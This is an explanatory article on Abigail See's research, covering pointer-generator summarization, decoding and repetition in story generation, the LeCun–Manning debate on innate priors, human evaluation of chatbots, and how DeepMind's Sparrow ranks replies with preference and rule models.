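# Abigail See's work on dialogue agents, generated text and watermarking

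## Abigail See's career and her Stanford research on summaries and stories

Abigail See is a research scientist at Google DeepMind in London. She works on natural language generation, the part of AI that deals with getting computers to write. For her PhD at Stanford University, she studied how neural networks summarize news articles, write stories and hold conversations. Her projects at DeepMind have included SynthID-Text, a watermark for text generated by language models.

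Abigail See grew up mostly in Cambridge, England, and studied pure mathematics at the university there from 2010 to 2014, according to her Stanford page. An internship at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, where she worked on proving that computer programs eventually stop, turned her towards computer science. She arrived at Stanford in 2015 barely able to code and with "only the vaguest notion" of what to work on, she recalled in *Working AI*, an interview published by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI during her doctorate. She chose language because communication interested her and is hard even for people. Christopher Manning supervised her, and in 2018 and 2019 they taught CS224n, Stanford's course on language processing with deep learning, which by then had 450 students and 20 teaching assistants. She also ran a discussion series called AI Salon, where in February 2018 she moderated a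 debate between Manning and Yann LeCun. She wrote up the debate in *deep learning structure and innate priors* (2018).

See finished her PhD in September 2021 and joined DeepMind in January 2022. A speaker biography that the University of Edinburgh published in June 2025 says she still works there and lists three projects, which are text watermarking, the AlphaEvolve coding agent and the generation of radiology reports. She is twelfth of 18 authors on *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) and sixth of 29 on *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues). Her position in these lists doesn't show much about what she contributed. Her role in the Stanford papers on summaries and stories is clearer, because she is the first author of both.

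### How a language model writes

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To produce prose, a program gives the model the text so far, picks one token based on those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Researchers call the picking procedure decoding, and the same model can produce very different text with different decoding procedures.

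Suppose a model gives the next word after "The rain has" a probability of 0.5 for "stopped", 0.3 for "started", 0.15 for "eased" and 0.05 for "teeth". Greedy decoding always picks "stopped". Beam search keeps several partial sentences as it generates and returns the one with the highest overall probability it finds. Plain sampling picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, so it picks "teeth" one time in twenty on average.

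Top-k sampling falls between these methods. The program keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws from them. With k = 2, "stopped" rises to 0.625, "started" rises to 0.375, and "teeth" cannot be chosen. With k = 1 the method is greedy decoding, and with k equal to the vocabulary size it is plain sampling. The temperature, T, also changes the probabilities, but without removing any tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 0.5 raises "stopped" to 0.68 and lowers "teeth" to below 0.01, a temperature of 2 brings them to 0.38 and 0.12, and a temperature of 1 changes nothing.

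The network's attention mechanism computes, at each step, how much weight to give each part of the input, with the weights summing to one. See illustrates this in her blog post *Taming Recurrent Neural Networks for Better Summarization* (2017) with a match report that begins "Germany emerge victorious in 2-0 win against Argentina". After writing "Germany", a summarizer may place most of its attention on "victorious" and "win" and use them to produce "beat", a word not in the report's opening.

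### Copying and generating in summaries

Extractive summarization systems select passages from the source, usually whole sentences, while abstractive systems write new text. See compares the first to a highlighter and the second to a pen. Most early work was extractive, because sentences copied from an article are at least grammatical and usually true to it. But some summaries, such as a plot synopsis of *Great Expectations*, can't be made by rearranging sentences from the source. In *Get To The Point*, See, Liu and Manning (2017) tried to give an abstractive system some of the reliability of an extractive one. See had begun the work as an intern at Google Brain.

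Their baseline was the standard design of the time, a pair of recurrent neural networks, which process text one word after another. The first network, the encoder, turns each word of the article into a vector (a list of numbers). The second, the decoder, writes the summary using attention over those vectors. When the baseline summarized a CNN report about Muhammadu Buhari's election as president of Nigeria, a placeholder appeared instead of his name, which was not in its fixed vocabulary, and the last sentence was gibberish. The summary also had his administration confident that it could "destabilize nigeria's economy", when in the article it was confident that it could thwart criminals.

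See conjectures that the network produces wrong words because its design makes copying needlessly hard. The decoder has to recover a word from its vector after several layers of computation, and similar words have similar vectors, so the network can replace Anna with Emily or Delhi with Mumbai. The problem is worst for rare words, because the training data contains too few examples for the network to learn useful vectors for them.

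The pointer-generator network adds a direct route from the article to the summary. At each step it computes the probability of the next word w as

P(w) = g · V(w) + (1 − g) · A(w)

Here V(w) is the probability that the decoder assigns to w from its fixed vocabulary, and A(w) is the total attention on all the places where w occurs in the article. At each step, the network computes the generation probability g, a number between 0 and 1, from the decoder's state, the attended part of the article and the previous word.

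Take the football report again, with "Germany beat Argentina" already written. Say that the vocabulary lacks the token "2-0", so that V is zero, but that 0.7 of the attention falls on it in the article. If g is 0.2, the probability of "2-0" is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A rival word, "on", might have 0.5 from the vocabulary and 0.05 from attention, which makes 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. So the network copies the score. Raise g to 0.9 and the order reverses, with 0.07 for "2-0" and 0.455 for "on". Copying needs a small g. (See's post has a slip here and asks for a large one.)

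Other groups had already combined pointing with generating, but some trained the pointer to operate only on names or on words outside the vocabulary. See and colleagues let the network learn when to copy, so it could also copy a word like "thwart", which was in the vocabulary but rare enough for the baseline to lose. This added only 1,153 parameters (adjustable numbers) to the existing 21.5 million or so.

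Copying did not stop the summaries from repeating themselves. For that the team adapted a technique from machine translation called coverage. The network keeps a running total of the attention that each word of the article has received so far, and this total feeds into the next attention calculation. Training also adds a penalty for going back over the same ground:

penalty = Σ min(aᵢ, cᵢ)

where aᵢ is the current attention on word i and cᵢ its coverage so far. Imagine an article of three words with coverage 0.9, 0.1 and 0 after the first step. Attention of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 at the second step costs 0.8 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.9. If the attention moves on to the third word instead, with weights 0, 0.1 and 0.9, the cost is only 0.1. The version for translation penalizes neglected words too, which makes sense when every word needs translating. A summary ought to neglect most of the article.

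The penalty was essential, because repetition did not noticeably fall when the team supplied the running total without it. Training with coverage from the start interfered with learning to summarize. The team instead added coverage for about two hours at the end, after three days of ordinary training, and this reduced the number of duplicated phrases to roughly the level of human-written summaries.

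### Scores, and a baseline of three sentences

The experiments used the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, which has 287,226 news articles for training and 11,490 for testing, each with a short summary published alongside it online. Articles average 781 tokens and summaries 56. ROUGE, the usual score, measures how much a generated summary overlaps with that online summary in single words (ROUGE-1), pairs of adjacent words (ROUGE-2) and the longest common sequence (ROUGE-L). METEOR also gives credit for synonyms, paraphrases and words with the same stem.

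| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with attention | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 | 13.20 |
| Pointer-generator | 36.44 | 15.66 | 33.42 | 16.65 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 | 18.72 |
| The article's first three sentences | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 | 22.21 |

The full model beat the only earlier abstractive system on this dataset. See and colleagues estimate the margin as at least two ROUGE points, but an exact comparison is impossible because the earlier group had replaced all names with codes. The full model did not beat a baseline that used the article's first three sentences as the summary.

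Part of the explanation is that reporters put the important facts first. The model itself scored higher when it received only the first 400 tokens of an article rather than the first 800. See and colleagues also blame ROUGE. One reference summary in the dataset reads "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". A good alternative, "smugglers profit from desperate migrants", shares no exact word with it and scores zero. Because an article can be summarized in many valid ways but is scored against only one reference, keeping the original wording is safer.

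That argument is sound within its limits, but the METEOR figures do not support it. See and colleagues' models score higher when METEOR also counts stems, synonyms and paraphrases, which they take as a hint that the models do some rephrasing. The model gained 1.40 points this way, but the three-sentence baseline, which rephrases nothing, gained 1.73.

A more direct measure is the share of summary sentences copied whole from the article, which was 35% for the model and 1.3% for the reference summaries. The generation probability g also indicates heavy copying, since it averaged 0.53 by the end of training but only 0.17 at test time. See and colleagues attribute the drop to the network receiving the correct previous word of the reference summary at each step in training, but only its own output at test time. At test time, g rose at the beginnings of sentences, at the joins between fragments,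 and at full stops that cut a copied sentence short. The model occasionally produced a word of its own, as in "manchester united beat aston villa 3-1", though the dataset contains many sports summaries with that pattern.

Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2018) tested the same pointer-generator network and confirmed that it produces summaries mostly by copying, so it is best thought of as a system that trims and joins extracts. They also proposed a way to adjust the amount of copying without retraining.

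### Which factual errors went away

Copying words from the article into the summary fixed the errors that came from losing them. One of See's examples is a story about Francis Saili, a New Zealand international rugby player who had signed for Munster. The baseline called him Dutch, could not produce his surname, and changed "a great addition to their backline" to a great addition to "their respective prospects". Both pointer-generator versions got his name and nationality right. See also counts the baseline's word "Irish" as a mistake, but Munster is an Irish side. In a summary of a tennis report, the baseline gave the wrong opponent and score for Andy Murray's win, and the full model got both right.

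Summaries could still combine words from the article into false statements. See's post mentions one in which Argentina beat Germany 2-0 when the opposite had happened. Every word in such a sentence can come from the article, so better copying of single words won't prevent the error. The Buhari example contains a milder error that See and colleagues don't mention. They label the summary from the pointer-generator without coverage accurate but repetitive, yet it places Buhari's planned fight against corruption "in the northeast part of nigeria". In the article, he plans to curb violence in the northeast, and the corruption is nationwide.

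See also reports that summaries sometimes focused on a secondary point or used a pronoun for someone they had not introduced. The full model's summary of the Buhari story has a similar problem, since it ends with "the win" but never mentions an election. *Get To The Point* gives examples of factual errors and says that details were "almost always" right, but it does not count the errors, so the paper does not show how often the spliced sentences were wrong.

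In *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention* (2019), Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan examined pointer-generator summaries by hand, with statistics and with human raters. They found the same heavy copying, along with grammatical sentences that were factually wrong, and traced the errors to attention jumping wrongly from one part of the article to another. This fits the splicing account well, as does See's observation, from her own visualizations, that mistakes tended to occur when the attention was scattered over many words. She ended her post by naming interpretability, the study of what networks have learned and how they represent it, as the most important direction for research.

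### Stories, and where repetition comes from

A story-generation model works from a prompt of a sentence or two, whereas a summarization model has a whole article. See told *Working AI* that methods which succeed at translation break down on open-ended tasks like story generation. OpenAI presented the language model GPT-2 in early 2019 with some impressive published samples, but it was unclear how typical they were. In *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?*, See, Pappu and colleagues (2019) set out to measure how GPT-2's extensive pretraining (initial training on a large body of general text) affected the stories it wrote.

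See's team compared two models. The Fusion Model, by Angela Fan and colleagues, had 255 million parameters and an elaborate architecture designed for stories, and was trained only on stories. GPT2-117, the smallest version of GPT-2 and the only one public at the time, had 117 million parameters and a general-purpose architecture. It had already been trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, and See's team trained it further on the same kind of stories. These came from WritingPrompts, a collection of 303,358 prompts and stories by users of a Reddit forum. The team kept only those short enough for GPT2-117 to process. They used each model to generate 1,000 stories of 150 words at each of several values of k, from 1 up to the full vocabulary, at temperature 1. Most studies at the time tested a single decoding setting.

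Pretraining helped most with sticking to the prompt. The team gave each model a human-written story and ten prompts, including the real one, and checked whether the story was most probable under the real prompt. GPT2-117 passed 80.16% of the time and the Fusion Model 39.8%, compared with 10% for random guessing. GPT2-117, a general design trained on more data, did better even though Fan's team had designed the Fusion Model's architecture specifically to tie stories to their prompts. At low k, however, GPT2-117 copied too much of the prompt's wording.

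To test coherence, the team took the first 15 sentences of a story and made 14 damaged versions, each with one pair of neighbouring sentences swapped. A model erred if it gave any damaged version a higher probability than the original. GPT2-117 erred on 2.17% of stories and the Fusion Model on 3.44%. Guessing would err on 93%, so both rates are very low and GPT2-117's advantage is small in absolute terms. GPT2-117 also used more rare words and more names.

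Pretraining made almost no difference to how repetitive the stories were. The measure was the number of different words in a story divided by its total number of words. Human stories scored 60.0%. At k = 10, the setting that Fan and colleagues had used, the Fusion Model scored 42.4%. GPT2-117 scored only slightly higher than the Fusion Model at most settings, although it had trained on 45 times as much data. At k = 2, GPT2-117 wrote "I've always been a strong man" twice in a row.

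Raising k did increase the variety of words in both models, bringing it close to the human level when See and colleagues sampled from the full vocabulary. The models had therefore learned the right rate of repetition, and the decoding method was distorting it. With small k, the program can pick only tokens that the model already rates as likely. Each repetition of a phrase makes the next more likely, and no improbable word arrives to break the loop. See and colleagues found that word probabilities rose over the course of the generated stories, fastest at small k. In human stories the probabilities rose only slightly, and surprising words appeared throughout.

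Besides repeating words, stories generated with low k had shorter sentences, fewer sentence patterns, too many verbs and pronouns, and too few adjectives. Their nouns were more concrete than those in human stories and their verbs less concrete, so the stories were full of mothers and queens but had very little action.

The finding may help explain the repetition in See's 2017 summarizer, which used beam search. Like sampling with a low k, beam search favours the most probable text. At the time, See guessed that the repetition came from the decoder relying too much on the previous word. Coverage reduced the repetition, but the 2017 paper reports results for only one decoding method, so the two studies do not settle how much of it was due to beam search.

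See and colleagues conclude that the models do not cause repetition and related problems. This is convincing for the statistics they measured, but less so for stories as people read them, because the full-vocabulary stories that matched human statistics were, by the team's own account, often fluent but lacking in common sense and coherence between sentences. People choose a low k to exclude improbable tokens that derail a text, and they could use a higher k with a model whose improbable tokens were better. The study had no human judges, and its measures captured the variety of the stories much better than their quality. The team recommended working on reasoning, knowledge and planning, so that text sampled from the full distribution would make sense, instead of patching the repetition caused by a low k.

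## The 2018 LeCun–Manning debate on innate priors

On 2 February 2018, See moderated an AI Salon debate between Christopher Manning, her supervisor, and Yann LeCun of Facebook and New York University, who developed the convolutional networks behind much of modern computer vision. The debate, titled "What innate priors should we build into the architecture of deep learning systems?", was about how much designers should build into a network and how much they should leave it to learn. See's story experiments bear on the same question.

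See published a write-up of the debate on her blog on 21 February, with time stamps that let readers check her summaries against the video. She had already named "the return of linguistic structure" as one of the four main trends of 2017 in deep learning for language. She found that LeCun and Manning agreed on more than people might expect, although one Twitter user had called the event "the AI equivalent of Batman vs Superman".

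### Two examples of an innate prior

An innate prior is an assumption about the data that designers build into a network's architecture before training. Convolutional networks assume that a useful pattern, such as an edge, can appear anywhere in an image. The network slides a small filter across the image and applies the same weights at every position, which is called weight sharing. A filter three pixels square has nine weights and fits in 98 × 98 = 9,604 positions on a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels. If each position had separate weights, there would be 86,436 to learn. With sharing there are only nine, and an edge in one corner of a training image improves edge detection everywhere. *Attentive Convolution* (2025) lists a further assumption, locality, which means that each filter covers only neighbouring pixels.

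Tree-structured networks, also called recursive networks, are built on the assumption that small phrases combine into larger ones. The network applies the same function f at each level of the sentence's grammatical tree, combining the vectors for two parts into one vector for the whole. "Small car factory" can be f(f(small, car), factory), a factory for small cars, or f(small, f(car, factory)), a car factory that is small. A network that processes words strictly in order has no such grouping built in and has to learn it from examples.

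### A necessary good or a necessary evil

Manning called structure a "necessary good". He argued that language is recursive, so networks for language should be too, and that the right structure lets a network learn more from less data and learn more abstract concepts. In his view, researchers with enormous amounts of data and computing power have little reason to look for such designs, because simple, inefficient systems can succeed through "glorified nearest neighbor learning", which roughly means matching new cases to similar ones from training. Manning said that this had "perverted the field" of computational linguistics. He did not oppose deep learning itself, and Manning (2015) had told colleagues worried about its arrival "Don't panic".

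He admitted that the correct assumptions are hard to find and that tree-structured networks had had mixed success. He also discussed *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, a paper whose result counts against the view that recursive data needs a recursive network. In it, a general sequence-to-sequence network with no built-in trees learned to work out the grammatical structure of sentences.

LeCun called structure a "necessary evil". He said that any built-in assumption will be wrong for some of the data and may soon be obsolete. He guessed that even convolutional networks, his own best-known work, might be obsolete in ten years. In his view, convolutions and similar devices are only "a meta-level substrate" that lets training succeed, and a network without them would work just as well but take longer to train.

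See asked LeCun about Manning's complaint about the field. She writes that she is still unsure what he thought of it, although he agreed that deep learning lacked basic principles. She also questioned whether bigger networks are necessarily better, thinking of a paper in which deeper networks sometimes did worse than shallower ones. She corrects herself in the write-up, because the same paper introduced residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and showed that they make very deep networks much easier to train. She concludes that "bigger is only better if you can train it effectively". The correction bears on the debate because a small piece of built-in structure made the extra size useful. This fits LeCun's view of structure as an aid to training, but it is harder to reconcile with his claim that leaving structure out only makes learning take longer.

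### Which comes first, structure or unsupervised learning

LeCun and Manning both thought progress depended on unsupervised learning, in which a system learns without labels or a set task, much as people learn by watching the world. They also agreed that reward should ideally be innate, so that understanding the world correctly is its own reward. LeCun wanted systems that constantly predict "everything from everything".

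Manning argued that a machine with the right structure can learn at the right level of abstraction and so needs less supervision. LeCun argued that good unsupervised learning makes built-in structure unnecessary. As an example, he said that the brain has no innate convolutional structure, yet learns the same edge detectors as a convolutional network.

See thought the difference was subtle and "perhaps mostly a chicken-and-egg distinction", in which Manning saw structure as the way to achieve unsupervised learning and LeCun saw unsupervised learning as the only long-term way to achieve structure. This understates the disagreement, because the two views lead to different predictions. Built-in structure should stop helping as data and methods improve if LeCun is right, whereas systems without it should continue to need far more data if Manning is right. Both predictions could be true.

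LeCun wanted systems to learn all their structure from the environment, while Manning wanted designers to supply "primitives and scaffolding", but not to return to hand-built grammars. See draws a useful distinction between hard-wired and learned structure. The recursion in a tree-structured network is hard-wired, whereas a network with attention computes the links between words anew for each input. The boundary is blurry, and LeCun and Manning disagreed about whether the layered hierarchy of a convolutional network is hard-wired or learned. See's own pointer-generator network has both kinds of structure, since she built in a mechanism for copying and the network learns when to use it.

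### Grammar from raw text

Manning himself later produced evidence that networks can learn grammar without being given it. He was the lead author of *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision* (2020), a study of models trained only to predict missing words from their context. Engineers had mostly taught machines grammatical structure with hand-labelled sentences. These models had no such labels, but they still learned major aspects of the hierarchical structure of sentences.

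McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for something more specific. If a network represented a sentence by just adding up its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. A network can avoid this by binding each word to a role, such as subject or object. The formula that the team tested is

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

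where fᵢ is the vector for a word, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. W and b then stretch, rotate and shift the result. For a small example, let A = 1 and C = 3, and let the roles "first" and "second" be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Leaving out W and b, CA becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), and AC becomes (1, 3). Plain addition gives 4 for both.

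The team fitted this formula to the internal vectors of trained networks, then replaced those vectors with the formula's output. The networks' behaviour changed little or not at all, and the team found this kind of structure in all seven large language models it tested. The team could also edit the vectors. When a network had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", moving "clever" to the other role made it behave as if the doctor had helped the clever lawyer. The formula worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject even when the word had never been a subject in the examples used for fitting.

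These results support LeCun's claim that networks can learn structure, and Manning's claim that structure matters for language. The most extensive tests covered only one model, GPT-OSS-20b. The results also don't address Manning's point about efficiency, because they show what the models learned, not how much less text a better design might have needed.

Both men have since offered explanations for why learning from raw text worked so well. In Latent Space's *Moonlake*, a podcast episode from April 2026, Manning said that text is already abstract because people designed language that way. Calling someone a condescending professor, for example, leaves out nearly everything a camera would record. LeCun gave a more mathematical reason in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). A model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite,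 but nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next video frame. LeCun had worked on predicting video for at least ten years, and said he had not expected this kind of learning to succeed mainly in language. The two explanations are compatible, and on Manning's account much of the structure he had wanted in the network was already in the data.

### Convolutional networks after eight years

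LeCun's ten years end in February 2028. The main competitor to convolutional networks is the vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them through attention, without a built-in preference for nearby patches. *Attentive Convolution* describes convolutional networks as "rapidly supplanted" by this design.

In an early experiment, summarized in *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested almost exactly what LeCun and Manning had disagreed about. They compared pure vision transformers with hybrids that received their input from a convolutional network. The hybrids did better on smaller data sets, as Manning would expect, but this advantage vanished on larger ones, which fits LeCun's view. The pure transformers were still improving at 300 million images. Some attention units in their lowest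 layers had come to focus on small neighbourhoods, an effect that was less marked in the hybrids. The pure transformers had apparently learned something like the early layers of a convolutional network. This resembles LeCun's argument about the brain, although these networks learned from labelled images.

Other work supports the point about small data sets. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons and attributes the advantage of convolutional networks on limited data to locality and weight sharing. Facebook AI's *Better computer vision models by combining Transformers and convolutional neural networks* (2021) presents a hybrid that did better mainly when data was scarce. LeCun's remark about training time also has some support. In *Neural Networks for Predicting Permeability Tensors of 2D Porous Media* (2025),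 a study of a single physics problem, transformers needed much longer training to converge than convolutional networks did.

But convolutional networks have not become obsolete. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) updated an older convolutional design with ideas from transformers, and the result competed well with transformers on major benchmarks. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested the common belief that convolutional networks fall behind on very large datasets. They trained a series of these networks on a very large collection of labelled images, using up to 110,000 hours of processor time. The networks matched the published results of vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computing, and the best reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. It is therefore doubtful that transformers did better because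 they dropped convolution. *ViT-5* (2026) still describes a field that has shifted to transformers, but notes that hybrids with stronger built-in assumptions often do better on moderately sized tasks. LeCun's guess has proved about half right so far, since convolutional networks have lost their dominance but remain competitive.

### Language, apes and world models

In the last minutes of the debate, LeCun said that language is "not that complicated" and not crucial to general intelligence, since orangutans are almost as intelligent as humans and have no language. Manning replied that language is how individual intelligence spreads and becomes the intelligence of a society. A 2018 blog post by a former student of Manning's, *LeCun: Language is the next frontier for AI—or not*, quotes LeCun as ranking language "number 300 in the list of 500 problems". The post points out that he regularly called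 language the next frontier around 2014.

LeCun's opinion of language has not improved since the debate. In April 2026, he said that language models "fool us into thinking they are smart" but are helpless in the physical world, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Later that year, he granted that they can pass the bar exam and write code but called them "completely useless" for data such as video and industrial sensor readings, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026).

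Manning told Latent Space that LeCun, "a dear friend", has never appreciated the power of language or of symbols in general. Like LeCun, he compared humans with apes. Chimpanzees have brains fairly similar to ours, excellent vision and better short-term memory, but humans are far ahead in planning and building, which Manning attributes to language. In 2018 he stressed that language lets people share knowledge. He now also calls it a tool for thinking, a term he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The comparison with apes is weak evidence for either man's view, because humans and apes differ in more than language.

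LeCun's position on symbols has changed. In 2015 he, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called for replacing rule-based manipulation of symbols with operations on vectors. By 2022 he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that everyone in deep learning accepts that human-like AI must manipulate symbols. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this a walk-back in Noema and quoted Manning, who sensed "some evolution" in LeCun's position. LeCun's position on innateness changed less, since he and Browning argued that systems should learn to use symbols. Marcus also points to a hard-wired module in LeCun's proposed architecture that computes an agent's discomfort. This module is consistent with LeCun's agreement in 2018 that reward should be innate. The architecture's five other built-in modules are harder to reconcile with his objections to hard-wired priors.

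LeCun and Manning now both work on world models, systems that predict how an action will change the world. Both want these predictions to be abstract and leave out most pixel detail. Manning's start-up, Moonlake AI, gets much of the abstraction from language, code and game engines. He said that "scale is good too" but that structure makes learning much more efficient. He spoke of working with "five orders of magnitude less data" than a system that starts from pixels, but he presented this as a bet and cited no measurement. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion for systems that learn the abstraction themselves. Both men therefore have a commercial interest in their side of the argument.

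LeCun's method trains a network to predict the vector for one view of something, such as part of an image, from the vector for another view. The network could make prediction trivial by giving everything the same vector. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, prevent this by pushing the vectors to spread out evenly in all directions. They report that the method works on more than 60 architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, which fits LeCun's earlier view that the architecture is a mere substrate. Yet they also write that researchers design a network's internals to include as much prior knowledge of the data as possible, and that the prediction task itself relies on such knowledge. LeCun's approach relies less on assumptions in the architecture, but people still supply some assumptions when they choose the views, for instance by deciding that two crops of a photograph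 should have related vectors.

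## Human judgements of dialogue, from chit-chat to Sparrow

See's story experiments had no human judges, but a study of conversation she had led earlier in 2019 depended on them. She did most of that work at Facebook AI Research. Scores based on word overlap, such as ROUGE, correlate little or not at all with people's opinions of a chatbot's replies. For *What makes a good conversation?*, See, Roller and colleagues (2019) asked people to chat with many versions of one chatbot and rate each on several qualities. Most earlier studies had collected a single overall rating, often of a single reply. See's team wanted to know which features of a whole conversation influenced such ratings.

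### Four attributes and two ways to control them

The chatbot was a recurrent network with attention, like See's summarizer. The team trained it on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges and then on PersonaChat, a dataset of conversations in which pairs of crowdworkers get to know each other while playing assigned characters. They varied four attributes of its replies: repetition, specificity (the use of rarer words), response-relatedness (how close a reply is in meaning to the partner's last message) and question-asking.

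One control method, weighted decoding, leaves the trained network alone and changes how it picks words. Each possible next word w gets the score

score(w) = log P(w) + Σ λᵢ fᵢ(w)

where P(w) is the network's probability for the word, each fᵢ measures some feature of it, and the researchers choose the weights λᵢ. One feature equals 1 if the word would complete a pair of words that the chatbot has already used in an earlier turn, and 0 otherwise. A weight of −3.5 on this feature multiplies the word's probability by about 0.03, so a repetition with a probability of 0.5 competes as if it had 0.015. A weight of minus infinity bans it.

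The other method, conditional training, retrains the network with an extra input, z. To control how often the chatbot asks questions, the team used values of z from 0 to 10 and trained each on examples in which that many tenths of the replies contained a question mark. At z = 7, the chatbot should therefore ask a question in about 70% of its turns, and it can still do so at suitable moments.

Weighted decoding works word by word, so a penalty on question words also discourages statements such as "I'm learning how to knit", and a large bonus for rare words produces gibberish. Conditional training mostly gave well-formed replies, but the network barely learned to control relatedness, which depends on the partner's message as well as the reply.

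### Enjoyable without seeming human

The team tested 28 versions, each with more than 100 crowdworkers. Each crowdworker chatted for six turns and then answered eight questions, most on a scale from 1 to 4. The engagingness question was "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?", and the humanness question was whether the partner was a bot or a person. The scores below are corrected for differences between raters.

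| Partner | Engagingness | Humanness | Making sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with plain beam search | 2.29 | 1.71 | 3.35 |
| With less repetition | 2.82 | 2.40 | 3.58 |
| With less repetition and rarer words | 2.96 | 2.44 | 3.54 |
| With less repetition and more questions | 2.99 | 2.35 | 3.47 |
| Human | 3.04 | 3.35 | 3.68 |

Reducing repetition accounts for about three quarters of the gain in engagingness from the first row to the fourth. With plain beam search, nearly 47% of the word pairs in the chatbot's replies had appeared in its earlier turns, compared with under 5% for people. The most engaging version asked a question in 65.7% of its turns, more than twice the human rate of 28.8%. That version's uncorrected score equalled that of the winner of a recent chatbot competition, which was trained on about 12 times as much data.

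This version scored almost as high as a person for engagingness but a full point lower for humanness. A humanness score of 2 means "probably a bot" and 3 means "probably a human", so many raters enjoyed talking to something they took for a machine. See and colleagues conclude that a chatbot need not be human-like to be enjoyable, and that researchers should measure more than one kind of quality. The second conclusion is safer, because human partners themselves scored only 3.04 for engagingness. Small talk between strangers playing assigned characters may not be much fun, which would leave little room for a better partner to stand out.

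The team suspected a similar limit in the ratings of interestingness, which hardly rose when the chatbot used rarer words. When crowdworkers instead compared two finished conversations side by side, they found one of the rarer-word versions more interesting 84% of the time. After reading 100 examples, the team also judged that one relatedness setting made the chatbot less likely to ignore its partner, but crowdworkers rated that version a slightly worse listener. See and colleagues guess that crowdworkers are less tolerant of slight nonsense and more tolerant of bland replies than researchers are.

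### Users who do not complain

Unlike paid raters, ordinary users often don't say when a chatbot's reply is bad. In *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, See and Manning (2021) studied Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford's entry in the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which the public talks to university chatbots. In a random sample of 100 replies from its neural component, 53 contained an error, such as ignoring the user or asking for something the user had already said. Only 8 of those 53 users expressed dissatisfaction in their next turn, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a reply was good. See and Manning then trained a model to predict, before the chatbot spoke, whether a reply would lead to dissatisfaction. In a blind comparison over 270 conversations, an evaluator preferred the reply with the lowest predicted dissatisfaction 46.3%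 of the time and a random alternative 35.6% of the time, a modest gain that rests on one person's judgement. Across different conversations, the predictions had no significant correlation with the chatbot's errors and depended more on whether the user was already annoyed. Detecting dissatisfaction after the fact is easier but still imperfect. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) found that users' next messages reveal it only to some extent.

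### How DeepMind trained Sparrow

See and Manning used predicted human reactions to choose between replies, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such predictions to train the model that writes the replies. People first judge samples of the model's output, and researchers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

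DeepMind used RLHF to build Sparrow, an agent that answers questions in conversation. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) started from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and a prompt containing a sample of good dialogue. See is the sixteenth of 34 authors. The statement of contributions lists her, with ten others, only under exploratory experiments, and not under the design of the agent, the evaluations or the writing.

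The team wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice" and "Do not make statements which are threatening". One rule, close to See's earlier concerns, forbids unnecessary repetition. Each rule had to make sense on its own, so a rater could apply it without reading the rest.

Raters had two main tasks. In the first, they picked the best of several possible replies. In the second, called adversarial probing, each rater tried to make Sparrow break one given rule, then reported whether it had. The team trained a separate reward model on each set of judgements. The preference model scores each reply, and raters are expected to choose a reply over one that scores a point lower about 73% of the time. The rule model estimates the probability that Sparrow followed a given rule in a dialogue.

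Sparrow can also search Google and base its reply on a passage of up to 500 characters from one of the results. Raters saw the passage beside the reply, which made factual claims easier to check.

For each turn, the full system generates eight candidate replies, four without a search and four with one, and shows the user the candidate with the highest value of

R = eᵖ / (eᵖ + eᵐ) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

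Here p is the reply's preference score, m is the average preference score, and rᵢ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule i. The first factor is the predicted chance that raters would choose this reply over an average one. The second factor is the geometric mean of the rᵢ, which is zero if any rᵢ is zero.

Suppose there are only two rules. Reply A has an average preference score, so its first factor is 0.5. Its rule scores are 0.9 and 0.4, whose geometric mean is √0.36 = 0.6, so its total is 0.30. Reply B's preference score is one point above average, so its first factor is 0.73, but its rule scores are 0.9 and 0.1. Their geometric mean is √0.09 = 0.3, so its total is about 0.22. Sparrow shows reply A, although raters would probably prefer B.

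The penalty for breaking one rule shrinks as the number of rules grows. If there are 23 rules and both replies score 1 on the other 21, the totals become about 0.48 for A and 0.66 for B, so B now wins despite a 90% chance of breaking a rule.

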